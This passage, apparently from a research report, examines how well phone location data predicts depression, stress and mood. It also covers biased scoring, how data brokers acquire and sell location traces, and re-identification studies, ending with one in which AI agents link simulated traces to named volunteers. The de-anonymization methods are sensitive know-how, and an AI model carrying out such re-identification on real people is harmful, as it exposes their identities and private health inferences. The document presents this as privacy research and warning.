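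The largest of the three is Zhang, Folarin and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal Relationships Between Depressive Symptom Severity and Phone-Measured Mobility*. They followed 290 people in the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom who had all had a diagnosis of depression within the previous two years. Half were aged 50 or over, which makes a useful change from students. Participants completed the PHQ-8 every two weeks, and the researchers matched each of 2,341 scores with the preceding fortnight of location data. Some of the correlations were:

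| Mobility feature | Within-person | Between-person |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Circadian rhythm | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Homestay | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Location variance | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| Distance | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Terhorst and colleagues cite this study as finding higher correlations within people than between them. That holds for only three of its 11 features (entropy, homestay and the number of places). The between-person correlation was larger for seven others, and the two were equal for one. The confusion probably comes from the abstract, which calls the within-person correlations "more significant". They were more statistically significant because they drew on 2,341 fortnights rather than 290 people, but the strongest of them, 0.15, accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

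An average over 290 people can hide large differences between them. Some patients may reliably stay in when their depression worsens, while others go out as usual, or walk more because they can't sit still. A personal model could work well for patients who reliably stay in. To identify them, a clinic would need months of location data and questionnaires from each patient, including at least one period when the depression worsened.

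Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changes in movement come before or after changes in mood. Their model used each fortnight's PHQ-8 score and movement to predict both measures in the next fortnight. More time at home and a less even spread of time among places came before higher scores, while higher scores came before a weaker daily rhythm of movement. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, by Stamatis and colleagues, in which time at home also preceded depressive symptoms.

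These effects were small. Homestay had a coefficient of 0.09 for the next PHQ-8 score, compared with 0.45 for the previous PHQ-8 score in the same model, so a psychiatrist who has last fortnight's questionnaire already has the more useful predictor. People who slept in more places had lower scores in the same fortnight but higher scores in the next. Zhang and colleagues suggest that travel may lift mood and be followed by a slump. This is possible, but they did not know why people traveled, and the measure would also count a trip to a parent's funeral.

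Two weeks may be too long to catch short-term changes. *Dynamic Bidirectional Associations* (2024) collected daily mood ratings from a Taipei cohort for up to six months. Seven of the 45 participants dropped out, leaving 38 for analysis, of whom 17 had major depression, 11 had bipolar disorder and 10 were healthy controls. The first analysis correlated eight mobility features with four moods over one week. Depressed mood correlated with lower location variance (−0.364) and lower normalized entropy (−0.353). Those were the only significant results among 32 correlations, and chance alone would produce one or two.

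They then examined day-to-day changes in the 28 patients. When depressed mood rose by one point on the five-point scale, the share of time spent at home rose by about 4 percentage points, or roughly an hour a day. When time at home rose from one day to the next, depressed mood was also higher on the second day, by about a quarter of a point for a change from no time at home to a full day there.

The paper describes these links as time-lagged, but some of the movement it treats as preceding the mood came after the mood rating. The ratings came mostly from a 12:45 p.m. prompt, while the second day's homestay covered the whole day. The analysis also did not adjust for the previous day's mood, so a low spell lasting several days could produce the link on its own. Some patients' worst days are missing because hospitals in Taiwan did not let psychiatric inpatients use their phones.

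Neither study tested whether a model could forecast a new score, which a relapse alert has to do. Ji and colleagues attempted a related test with OAK-Mind, a system built on a general-purpose language model. It starts from a person's answers to the PHQ-2, the two PHQ-9 questions about low mood and loss of interest, scored together from 0 to 6. It compares two weeks of phone and wearable data from that time with two weeks recorded before a second questionnaire at least 50 days later. The language model interprets changes in sleep, activity, mobility and phone use separately, then combines the four interpretations to estimate how the person would answer the two questions at the time of the second questionnaire.

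In GLOBEM, a dataset on college students, OAK-Mind correctly labeled 56% of 124 people as improved, stable or worse. Always guessing "stable", the most common answer in the training data, scored 45%. The best of five conventional models scored 47%, and one adapted from earlier work by Saeb's group scored 39%. In a second student dataset with 40 people, OAK-Mind scored 52%, compared with 40% for always guessing the same label.

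This is progress on a hard task, since the system received no training examples. But 56% accuracy on 124 people means only about 14 more correct answers than the constant guess, and in the smaller dataset the difference is about five people. OAK-Mind also uses the first questionnaire score, which the constant guess ignores. That score is informative because someone who starts at 0 cannot improve and someone who starts at 6 cannot get worse. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the questionnaire rather than the sensors. A correct label does not always mean much either, because a one-point change counts as improvement or worsening.

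### Stress, and tests on unseen people

A stress model's accuracy depends heavily on whether its training data included the person being tested. If a researcher has 30 days of stress reports from each of 48 students and randomly sets aside a quarter of the days for testing, almost every student appears in both the training and the test data. A model can then learn to identify a student by where they spend their evenings, learn that this student is nearly always stressed, and get their test days right without learning anything about stress in general. Testing only on students who were left out of the training data prevents this. It also matches the situation of a company that has someone's location trace but no record of that person's moods.

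Phan and Le tried both tests on StudentLife, the same class of 48 students that Saeb et al. used. They had 1,131 days with stress reports and counted a day as stressful if the typical answer was at least "a little stressed". Accuracy was 65% to 68% when they tested on randomly chosen days, but 60% to 62% when they trained on all students but one and tested on that one. Recognizing students from the training data may explain part of the gap, since the features identified individual students much more often than chance. Phan and Le also rebalanced stressed and unstressed days differently in the two tests, which could account for some of it.

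Whether 60% is good depends on how often students were stressed. If they were stressed on 60% of days, a program that always answered "stressed" would also be right 60% of the time. Phan and Le report an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of about 70% for unseen students. This doesn't show that 60% is good, because at that same rate of stress, always answering "stressed" would give an F1 score of 75%.

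Accuracy also varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 14 to 18 percentage points, so the model must have done no better than a coin toss for some of them. Someone applying it to a new person would not know in advance whether it would do any better for that person.

Stress correlated more strongly with the week of the term (0.15) than with any measure of where students went. The next strongest correlation was with apparently having skipped a class two days earlier (0.12). Time spent traveling (0.09), working (−0.09) or on recreation (−0.08) had slightly weaker correlations. Phan and Le suggest that work gave students company and a break from studying. Students with a spare afternoon may also be more likely both to take a shift and to feel relaxed, and correlations this small can't distinguish the two explanations.

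The repeated use of StudentLife makes the evidence look broader than it is. Researchers reuse it because it is public and contains raw coordinates, which most later datasets withhold for privacy. But similar results from several models may reflect only one computer science class from more than a decade ago. A new method that does slightly better on those 48 students might not do better on other people.

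Even the harder test doesn't compare a personal stress model with simply predicting the person's usual state every day. If Maya, the office worker from the earlier example, reports stress on four days out of five, then always predicting stress for her is 80% accurate. A model trained on her own history has to beat that figure by correctly identifying days when her stress differs from usual. Otherwise, her employer could learn as much by asking her once whether she is usually stressed.

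### Happiness and passing mood

In the best-known result on happiness, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2020, Heller and colleagues reported that people felt more positive on days when their location varied more. The result compares a person's days with each other, so it is little help in judging who is happy with life overall. The effect could also run both ways, since an outing can cheer people up and cheerful people are more inclined to go out.

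Participants in the Taipei study also rated how elated they felt, which allows a partial comparison. Elation had no significant link with any of the mobility features, including location variance and normalized entropy. However, elation can be a symptom of mania in people with bipolar disorder, and few of these patients had manic symptoms during the study, so the result is weak evidence against a link between varied movement and ordinary good mood.

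Some earlier results in phone-based mood detection also did not hold up. MoodScope, a widely cited system from 2013, inferred mood from how people used their phones, but Saeb et al. note that a later attempt to replicate it failed. This was partly why they checked their own results on new data.

The more recent *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (Kalpande, Shirke and Lone, 2026) used 54,717 mood reports from 167 students in China, Denmark, India, Mexico, Paraguay and the United Kingdom. The students rated their mood from very positive to very negative about every half hour. Negative answers were so rare that the researchers merged the five ratings into positive, neutral and negative. For each report, a model received phone data from five minutes before to five minutes after.

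The study's best model reached an AUC of 0.744, averaged across the three moods, when tested on students who were not in its training data. It combined a part shared by all six countries with a part trained separately in each. Each country's data stayed in that country to protect privacy. The model was personalized by country, so two students in Denmark got the same model however different their lives were.

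The AUC also varied widely around the average. It was roughly 0.78 to 0.88 in India, Mexico, Paraguay and the United Kingdom, about 0.65 in Denmark and only about 0.52 in China. Kalpande and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to missing sensor data, which made them discard 17 features. India had 19 participants, so each round of testing there included about four new students, and one unusual student could change the result a lot.

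The figure would probably be lower in a fresh test. Two established methods of the same general type scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on these data, which is no better than guessing. The new model started at 0.55 and reached 0.744 only after the researchers had tried several designs and much longer training. They made those choices using results from the same held-out students. Picking the best of many scores on one test tends to overstate a model's accuracy, so testing it on students from a seventh country would give a more reliable estimate.

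Time scale may explain some of the difference between the results for depression, stress and happiness. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, covers two weeks, which is long enough for a location trace to show whether someone has stopped going out. Daily stress has to be inferred from a single day's movements, and work or classes determine many of those. Happiness can change within minutes without affecting a person's movements, for example when a student reads good news on a bus.

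### What location adds to other data

Many of the newer systems combine location with other data, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what a location trace alone could reveal. Only 17 of the 59 features that Kalpande and colleagues calculated come from location. The others cover things like screen use, notifications, steps and nearby Bluetooth devices. OAK-Mind also combines four kinds of behavior. Neither system's main result would apply to a data broker's file containing only coordinates and times.

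In Müller and colleagues' national sample, demographics alone gave an AUC of 0.59, and adding 170 mobility features and step counts raised it to only 0.60. An insurer that already knew a customer's age, gender and education would have gained almost no accuracy by buying two weeks of that customer's movement data.

For stress, the measured accuracy depends on how the model is tested. Phan and Le quote an earlier model by Harit and colleagues that reached 61% accuracy on StudentLife from GPS alone and 67% with activity, Wi-Fi and phone records added. Those figures come from tests on randomly chosen days, so some of the gain could come from easier recognition of students already in the training data. Phan and Le's own comparison is more informative because it used unseen students. Their model was 62% accurate using only location and the date, and its accuracy stayed at 62% when they added class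 timetables, deadlines and records of repeat visits.

Other kinds of phone data may carry more information about depression than location does. Müller and colleagues cite a study by Eichstaedt and colleagues that predicted depression from Facebook posts with an AUC of 0.69 among 686 patients at one urban clinic. They expect language to generalize better than movement, because a person who writes that everything feels pointless gives context that a record of a day at home lacks. Terhorst and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for a model based on app, screen and network use. Figures that high are a reason to check whether the same people appeared in both the training and test data.

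A broader review does not resolve the question. Alam and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2025 and found 47 that used phones or wearables with people who had a clinical diagnosis. Location was among the most common types of data. Twenty-eight studies collected it, usually alongside other types. Seventeen studies did not describe how they cleaned or prepared their data, although these choices can change the results. The studies measured such different outcomes that Alam and colleagues did not calculate an average accuracy.

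Most of those studies were also about illnesses other than depression. Nineteen covered schizophrenia and related disorders, twelve covered bipolar disorder, and seven covered depression. A change in movement may be easier to spot before a manic or psychotic episode than in mild depression, so success with bipolar or schizophrenia patients would not show that a phone can detect mild depression.

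## Working out what one score says about one person

An AUC measures how well a model ranks pairs of people, but a doctor or employer usually has one person and one score. They need the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on the AUC, the threshold for flagging someone and how common the condition is.

### A thousand people and one threshold

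Take 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, and a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of the healthy, or 180 people. How many depressed people the model flags depends on how far apart the two groups' scores are. This calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve in each group, with the same spread but different averages. Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, give the formulas for that case:

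- AUC = Φ(*d*′ ÷ √2)
- share of depressed people flagged = Φ(Φ⁻¹(share of healthy people flagged) + *d*′)

Here *d*′ is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ runs the same calculation backwards. For an AUC of 0.57, the result in Müller and colleagues' national sample, the steps are:

1. Φ⁻¹(0.57) is 0.176, and multiplying by √2 gives a *d*′ of 0.25. The average depressed person scores a quarter of a standard deviation above the average healthy person.
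2. Φ⁻¹(0.20) is −0.84, so the threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the healthy average.
3. −0.84 + 0.25 is −0.59, and Φ(−0.59) is 0.28. The model flags about 28 of the 100 depressed people and misses 72.
4. It flags 28 + 180 = 208 people in total, and 28 ÷ 208 is about 13%.

Without the score, a person in this group has a 10% chance of being depressed. A flag raises that chance to 13%, and no flag lowers it to 9%.

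With the AUC of 0.82 from the student sample, *d*′ is 1.29. The model flags about 67 depressed people and the same 180 healthy ones, so the positive predictive value is 27%, which means nearly three out of four flags are still wrong.

A stricter threshold produces fewer false flags, but it also misses more depressed people:

| Healthy people flagged | Depressed people flagged, AUC 0.57 | Flags that are right | Depressed people flagged, AUC 0.82 | Flags that are right |
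|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 (20%) | 28 | 13% | 67 | 27% |
| 45 (5%) | 8 | 15% | 36 | 45% |
| 9 (1%) | 2 | 17% | 15 | 63% |

The weaker model is wrong about most of the people it flags at every threshold in the table.

The bell-curve assumption matters more for the bottom row than for the top one. Austin and Steyerberg (2012) ran simulations with skewed and flat distributions in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* and found that the formula linking the AUC to the gap between averages stayed reasonably accurate. But models with the same AUC can flag different numbers of people. Suppose 14 of the 100 depressed people barely leave their beds and score higher than everyone else, while the other 86 move exactly as healthy people do. The AUC is again 0.57, so the AUC alone doesn't show whether such a group exists. At the 20% threshold, the model flags 31 depressed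 people, close to the 28 calculated above. At the 1% threshold, it flags 15 depressed people and 9 healthy ones, so most of the people it flags are depressed.

An assumed depression rate of 10% is somewhat low for the United States. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) puts the rate at 13.1% of people aged 12 and over, counting anyone who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9. At that rate, 17% of the people the weaker model flags would be depressed, which is still only 1.3 times the overall rate.

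The PHQ-9 questionnaire itself, a standard screening tool, also produces more wrong flags than right ones. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and Sun, 2021) pooled data from 100 studies with 44,503 participants. Compared with semi-structured interviews, the usual cut-off of 10 correctly identified 85% of people with major depression and 85% of those without it. Among the same 1,000 people, it would flag 85 correctly and 135 wrongly, so 39% of the flags would be right. A doctor follows up a flag by interviewing the patient, which can clear most of the 135.

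### Why a weak score can still pay

A clinic that interviewed all 208 people flagged by the weaker model would find 28 with depression, compared with about 21 if it interviewed 208 people chosen at random. Seven extra patients is a small benefit for tracking a thousand people's movements for two weeks, and the 72 depressed people the model missed might take the lack of a flag as reassurance.

If a score leads a manager to suspect that an employee has depression, the manager still can't tell from the score whether the employee is one of the 28 flagged people who have it or one of the 180 who don't. The 13% describes the 208 flagged people as a group.

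*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that a statistical rule has to give the same prediction to everyone with the same data. If predictions are scored by their average squared error, the best prediction for each person is the rate of the condition among people with that data. Insurers have built a business on such averages, but someone affected by a decision cares about their own case. Recht retells the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg can correct the prediction, but a location trace would show only that Glotz stayed in, without the reason.

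A manager who ignored the model and studied the employee's movements on the same map would probably do no better. Recht cites a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 predictions, in which human judgment did substantially better than a mechanical rule in fewer than 6%. The clinician's advantage comes from getting new information by asking the patient questions.

Advertisers who want to reach depressed people don't need to be right about any one person. They can use a flagged group that contains 1.3 times as many depressed people per thousand as the general population. Companies already sell audiences that are about this weakly targeted. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, checked more than 90 audiences from 19 data brokers, built from web browsing rather than location, against what people had reported about themselves.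 About 73% of people labeled "travel interested" were interested in travel, compared with an estimated 56% of the population, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio for sports was the same. Both ratios are rough. The travel baseline, for example, is the share of Australians who hold a passport.

Whether a ratio of 1.3 is profitable depends on the price of targeting. Neumann and colleagues estimate that a thousand banner ads cost an advertiser $1.67 without targeting and $4.20 with it, about 2.5 times as much. Video ads cost $11.98 and $18.90, or about 1.6 times as much. An advertiser paying all those fees would lose money on an audience only 1.3 times better than random. But the data accounted for just $1.33 of the cost, so an advertiser who bought video ads and avoided the other targeting fees would pay 11% more per ad to reach a third more people with depression.

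Suppose each depressed customer costs an insurer $3,000 a year more in claims than other customers. The average extra cost is then about $400 for flagged customers and $274 for the rest. Leaving aside what the law allows, the insurer could charge every flagged customer $126 more a year to cover the difference, although 87% of them would not be depressed. In practice the insurer would gain less, because location adds little to what it already knows about its customers.

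A score can be too weak for a doctor to act on but strong enough for sorting customers, because sorting only requires that the flagged group differ slightly from the average and that the data be cheap.

### Whose scores are wrong

A model can be wrong more often for some groups than for others. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, examined this in data from 650 people across the United States, each followed for 16 weeks between 2019 and 2021. Their model used two weeks of location, phone use and estimated sleep to predict whether someone scored at least 10 on the PHQ-8, and they tested it on people outside its training data.

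The model's AUC was 0.55. The National Institute of Mental Health, in *Smartphone Data May Not Reliably Predict Depression Risk in Diverse Groups*, called the model "only moderately accurate", which overstates its accuracy, since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Among the 1,000 people in the worked case, it would flag about 25 of those with depression, and 12% of its flags would be right. The study had deliberately recruited people with symptoms, so 46% of its records counted as depressed. In a sample like that, 52% of flags at the same threshold would be right. A company that relied on the 52% figure would greatly overestimate how often the model's flags would be right for its staff.

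The model overestimated risk for people who were older, female, Black, low-income, unemployed or on disability, and underestimated it for people who were younger, male, White, high-income, insured or employed. To measure this, Adler and colleagues compared the scores of healthy people in one group with those of depressed people in other groups. The healthy person should score lower, and random scoring would achieve this 50% of the time. Healthy unemployed people scored lower than depressed people with a different employment status in only 38% of comparisons. Healthy people with family incomes below $20,000 scored lower than depressed people with other incomes in 42%.

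If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, the 38% figure means a threshold that catches 20% of depressed people in the other employment groups would wrongly flag about 34% of healthy unemployed people.

Müller and colleagues had found no strong bias against minority groups in their much larger sample. The two results are compatible because Müller and colleagues checked how well the model ranked people within each group. A model can rank people perfectly within each of two groups and still give every healthy member of one a higher predicted risk than every depressed member of the other. Adler and colleagues give a simulated example in which the AUC is 1.00 among both younger and older people, but 0.75 when the two groups are combined. Müller and colleagues also didn't compare groups by income, employment or insurance, where the later study found some of its clearest problems.

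Part of the explanation is that movement was related to depression in opposite ways in different groups. In this table, a negative coefficient means that more of the feature went with a lower risk of depression, and a positive one means that it went with a higher risk:

| Mobility feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Circadian movement | Employed (−0.16) | On disability (0.44) |
| Entropy | Income $60,000 to $99,999 (−0.34) | Income under $20,000 (0.35) |
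| Share of fixes in motion | Insured (−0.15) | Uninsured (0.32) |

Adler and colleagues suggest that poorer people may travel for stressful reasons, such as visiting benefits offices. During the pandemic, movement could also mean going to a job with a high risk of infection. The pattern might be weaker in an ordinary year, and the sizes of the coefficients are uncertain because some of these groups were small (only 43 people were uninsured).

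The model learned mainly from people with jobs and insurance that regular, varied movement goes with a lower risk. Someone without a job has no commute, so their days may look irregular and their score may rise even if they feel well. An exhausted cleaner who crosses the city between three jobs may get a low score. If an employer rejected every applicant above the threshold, it would turn away a disproportionate number of unemployed, disabled and Black applicants, even without asking about employment, disability or race. Removing income, race and employment from the data would not prevent this, because the model never had that information.

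The model's higher scores for poor people mostly reflected their circumstances. Among people with family incomes under $20,000, its AUC was 0.46, so it could not tell who was depressed. Higher rates of depression could justify higher scores for poor people, since Brody and Hughes found depression in 22.1% of people below the poverty line and 7.4% of people with family incomes at least four times that level. But they cannot justify the model's overrating of older people, because depression was least common among people aged 60 and over, at 8.7%.

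Scores that are too low also do harm if a health service relies on them. Depressed men are already less likely than depressed women to see a therapist (33.2% against 43.0% in a year, according to Brody and Hughes), and a model that underestimates depression in men could widen the gap.

Adler and colleagues' personalized models, trained on each person's own history, reached an AUC of 0.68, but repeating a person's first PHQ-8 result for every later date achieved an AUC above 0.80. A clinic can use that questionnaire instead of tracking patients, but a company scoring strangers has no questionnaire results, so the weak model may be the best it can get.

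### Does inaccuracy make the technique harmless?

Someone who learns that the weaker model flagged a stranger has learned very little about the stranger's mental health, because the model's mood score is barely better than guessing. This inaccuracy partly protects people's secrets, but the score could still harm them in other ways.

But decisions based on a score can harm people whether or not the score is correct. The 180 healthy people in the worked case could lose a promotion or pay a higher premium because of a condition they don't have. A weaker model makes this worse, because a larger share of the people it flags are healthy. Müller and colleagues' result was weak, but they still warned against basing consequential decisions on such inferences and called on policymakers to protect people from them.

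The errors also don't cancel out over time, as random errors might. If a healthy night-shift worker's routine looks like depression this month, it will probably look like depression next month too, and to every company that buys the same score. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), Neumann, Tucker and colleagues found that data brokers profile better-off people more accurately than poorer people. Brokers are also less likely to have any profile of poorer people, which may spare some poorer people a wrong label.

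A business can keep using a score that doesn't work without finding out. An advertiser can at least compare sales with and without it, but an employer who passes over a flagged applicant never sees how that person would have done in the job, so the mistake doesn't appear in the company's records. Buyers also have little to check a score against. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, found that only 2% of passive-sensing studies tested their models on outside data. In tests from late 2016, reported by Neumann and colleagues in 2019, brokers were selling labels for men that were right 42% of the time on average, when picking people at random would have been right about half the time.

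People wrongly flagged as depressed are the most likely to spot the error, but they seldom learn of the flag. A patient who fills in a PHQ-9 knows that someone is checking for depression and can explain an odd answer. But a company can calculate a mood score without contacting the phone's owner. If it uses the score to decide which applicants to interview, an applicant who isn't depressed but stayed home with a broken ankle sees only a rejection and has no reason to mention the injury.

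## Finding out who can get the trace and whether it leads to a name

A company can calculate mood scores for strangers only if it can get their location traces. In the United States, data brokers have sold such traces for years. Most of their data comes from apps, such as weather or shopping apps, that users have allowed to see their phone's location.

### From an app to a data broker

Many apps contain ready-made code from other companies, called software development kits (SDKs). When someone lets an app use their location, the SDKs in it get the same access, because phones have no separate location permission for SDKs.

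An advertising SDK earns money for the app maker by filling space on the screen, often through an automated auction called real-time bidding. An advertising company sends a description of the phone and its user to potential buyers, sometimes thousands, who bid to show an ad. The description can include the phone's location and its advertising identifier, a code that Android or iOS assigns to each device so that marketers can recognize it. Only one bidder wins the space, but the others receive the data too, so a broker can join auctions mainly to collect it. The FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint* alleges that the broker Mobilewalla did this, and that in 2021 it obtained identifiers paired with locations for more than 183 million devices.

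In August 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a US digital rights group, published an investigation of how advertising SDKs handle location. Its staff read the public developer documentation of dozens of widely used SDKs. They singled out four that collect location by default on Android whenever the app has permission:

| SDK | Reach claimed by its maker |
|---|---|
| InMobi | more than 2 billion users |
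| Verve's HyBid | more than 1.5 billion users, in over 10,000 apps |
| BidMachine | more than 600 million users |
| Huawei's Petal Ads | more than 85,000 apps |

These figures overstate how many people's locations the SDKs collect, because many of the apps will not have location permission and some app makers turn the sharing off. But app makers tend to keep default settings, and have a financial reason to keep this one. According to InMobi's guide, ads sold with location data typically earn more.

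EFF also inspected the network traffic of two apps containing BidMachine's SDK, QR Scanner (more than 50 million downloads) and GPS Speedometer (more than 10 million). Both sent precise coordinates to BidMachine, whose documentation had said that it did not collect precise location. BidMachine corrected the documentation after EFF contacted it, but kept the default. EFF traced the coordinates only as far as BidMachine, so the test is not evidence that a broker received them.

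The four SDKs do not all collect equally precise data. Verve's code rounds coordinates to two decimal places, which narrows a phone's location to about half a square mile, by EFF's estimate. That could still distinguish home from an office across town, but not from a friend's house on the next street.

Brokers also buy from one another. Gravy Analytics, the subject of an FTC complaint in December 2024, got its data from suppliers that had sometimes bought it from other suppliers. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc* quotes the company's claim to process over 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. Gravy sold raw traces to businesses, while its subsidiary Venntel sold to government contractors. Customers could draw a boundary around a building and get the identifiers of phones that had been inside, or search at least three years of past data. Venntel told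 potential customers that it had tracked one device for 90 days and figured out where its user slept and worked.

According to EFF, an anti-LGBTQ+ group used purchased app data to expose a priest, and a broker called Near Intelligence sold political groups the locations of people who had visited reproductive health clinics. Both buyers relied on the places people had visited and did not need a mood score. Only five US states now ban the sale of precise geolocation.

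### The Gravy Analytics leak

People can also get location data without paying for it. In January 2025, hackers announced that they had broken into Gravy Analytics and posted a sample of its data on a Russian forum. The 1.4-gigabyte sample held around 30 million records, mostly from the first days of that month, according to Kaspersky's *Geolocation data brokers*. It covered people in many countries, including the United States and Russia.

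The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz lists precise coordinates, times, customer lists and labels such as "LIKELY_DRIVING" among the data reportedly stolen. Malwarebytes' *Massive breach at location data seller* reports that a researcher extracted the names of 3,455 apps from the sample, including Tinder and many games. EPIC's *These pregnancy apps may be sources for a location data broker* lists pregnancy apps as possible sources too. When journalists contacted the app makers, many denied any relationship with Gravy. They may have been telling the truth, since a broker can get an app's data through an advertising auction without dealing with its maker.

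The full extent of the theft is less certain, as the hackers' claims ranged from 10 to 17 terabytes. TechRadar's *Privacy of millions worldwide compromised as huge data location broker got hacked* quotes an estimate of 217 billion locations, but this figure comes from scaling the sample up to 10 terabytes. The sample covers too few days for the two-week mobility features used in depression research, but it could still show that a phone had been at a clinic. The company can't take the data back from people who copied it.

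### Lists about mental health

Someone who wants to know who has depression may be able to buy a list instead of a location trace. For a Duke University study published in 2023, Joanne Kim asked 37 data brokers for mental health data. Eleven were willing and able to sell it, including data on people with depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. Brokers can compile such lists from purchases, surveys or web browsing, so her findings are not evidence that any of them had inferred mood from location data.

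Gravy used location to build lists about health. The FTC alleges that it offered more than 1,100 audience segments, including "Women's Health" and "Elder Care Interest". For one customer, it drew boundaries around breast cancer events and supplied the identifiers of the phones that had been there. The same method would work for a psychiatric clinic or a depression support group. Gravy also sold a "persona" product that listed every segment attached to a particular phone.

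### Carriers, cars, work phones and research data

Mobile carriers can locate a phone without any app because phones regularly connect to nearby cell sites. Until 2019, AT&T and Verizon sold customers' locations through intermediaries to companies offering services such as roadside assistance. One of these companies, Securus, located phones for law enforcement. Officers were supposed to upload a warrant or other authorization, but a Missouri sheriff reportedly got location data by uploading irrelevant documents. *Location data stories* (Bode, Cushing and Masnick, 2026) quotes a consumer advocate who says bounty hunters also used the carriers' data.

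The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million in 2024 for failing to protect location data. Both paid, then argued in court that the FCC had violated their right to a jury trial. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument 8–1 in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*, decided on June 4, 2026. It reasoned that an FCC fine does not by itself oblige a carrier to pay. If a carrier refuses, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the case to a jury from scratch.

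So the FCC can keep issuing such fines, but a carrier willing to wait for a lawsuit doesn't have to pay immediately. The Court did not decide whether the carriers' sales of location data had broken the law. Earlier, in August 2025, T-Mobile lost a separate challenge to a $92 million penalty, The Record reports.

A connected car can record its position and send it to the manufacturer, even when the driver's phone is off. The car's trace gives a less complete picture of one person's routine than a phone's does, because it misses journeys on foot or by train and a family may share the car. An employer that manages its staff's phones may be able to install an app that reports their location. The employer would then have traces already linked to names and would not need a broker.

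People outside the research team can also get research data, as happened with the StudentLife coordinates. Zhang and colleagues instead shifted each participant's coordinates by a different random amount. This hides which clinic or street someone visited but preserves the shape of their movements, so the researchers could still calculate time at home and entropy. Shifting therefore protects much better against inferences from places than against inferences from movement patterns.

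### From a trace to a name

Some companies sell the link between advertising identifiers and names. A trace can therefore lead to a name, although brokers often call their data anonymous because each trace carries only an identifier. The FTC alleges that at least one of Gravy's suppliers advertised a service connecting advertising identifiers to names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. Gravy also encouraged businesses to match its data with their own customer records, and said it recognized 60% of those customers. An insurer might therefore get named traces just by matching the data with its customer list.

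Even without such a service, people's movements can identify them. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues studied phone records of 1.5 million people, with locations only as precise as the carrier's antennas and times rounded to the hour. Four random points from each record were enough to single out 95% of the people. If a coworker knows that Maya, the office worker from the earlier example, was at a meeting on Monday, the dentist on Tuesday, the gym on Thursday and her sister's flat on Saturday, hers may be the only trace that fits, and the coworker can then read the rest of it.

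The percentage depends on how much data there is about each person. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in Shenzhen, where phone records were sparser, and that further points raised this only to about 80%. A larger dataset gives less protection than one might expect. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) reports that four points still singled out up to 93% of people in data with hourly times and a resolution of about one square kilometer.

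Home and work locations are particularly useful for identifying someone, because they appear repeatedly in a trace and other people often know them. Golle and Partridge (2009), in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, calculated how many US workers share the same pair. If an attacker knows both locations to the nearest census block, often a single city block, the median worker shares the pair with nobody. The median group sharing a pair grows to 21 people if the attacker knows only the census tracts, which are closer to neighborhoods, and to 34,980 if the attacker knows only the counties.

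More recent work tested a dataset whose publishers had tried harder to disguise it. YJMob100K contains 75 days of movements by 100,000 people in Japan, with the real coordinates and dates replaced by positions on an unnamed grid and numbered days. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, reversed this in two steps:

1. They rotated and flipped the grid in eight ways and compared where people were concentrated with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. Nagoya matched best, and small adjustments then aligned the grid with real coordinates.
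2. They identified weekends from the commuting pattern and found five other days on which people behaved as if they were off work, one of them a Tuesday. Only one run of dates between 2015 and 2024 had public holidays on all five days, and it began on September 15, 2019. A day of unusually little movement then fell on the date Typhoon Hagibis hit Japan.

In the restored data, two random points singled out about 97% of people. About 68% had a home and work pair that nobody else in the dataset shared, and adding the next most visited place raised this to 91%. Mishra and colleagues chose not to name anyone. A pair that is unique among 100,000 people may fit several people in a large city, so an attacker would often need to know that the target was in the dataset. The attack also relied on everyone's coordinates being disguised in the same way, so it would not work directly on Zhang and colleagues'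 data, where each person's coordinates are shifted differently.

Even when all identifiers are removed, trips can still be linked to the same person. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, Ströbl and Kapp (2025) used GPS data on separate trips in Berlin and Beijing, with no record of who had made them. After they grouped trips that probably belonged to the same person, four random points were enough to recover a significant share of an individual's trips.

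After singling out a trace, someone still has to find the person's name, which used to take a skilled person's time. Thees, Müller and Templ gave that job to AI agents in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026). They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone data for each, using the person's real home and workplace and invented leisure stops. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the two main locations, looked up the addresses and checked how many households lived in the building. They also searched public directories, company websites and social media for a resident who fitted both places.

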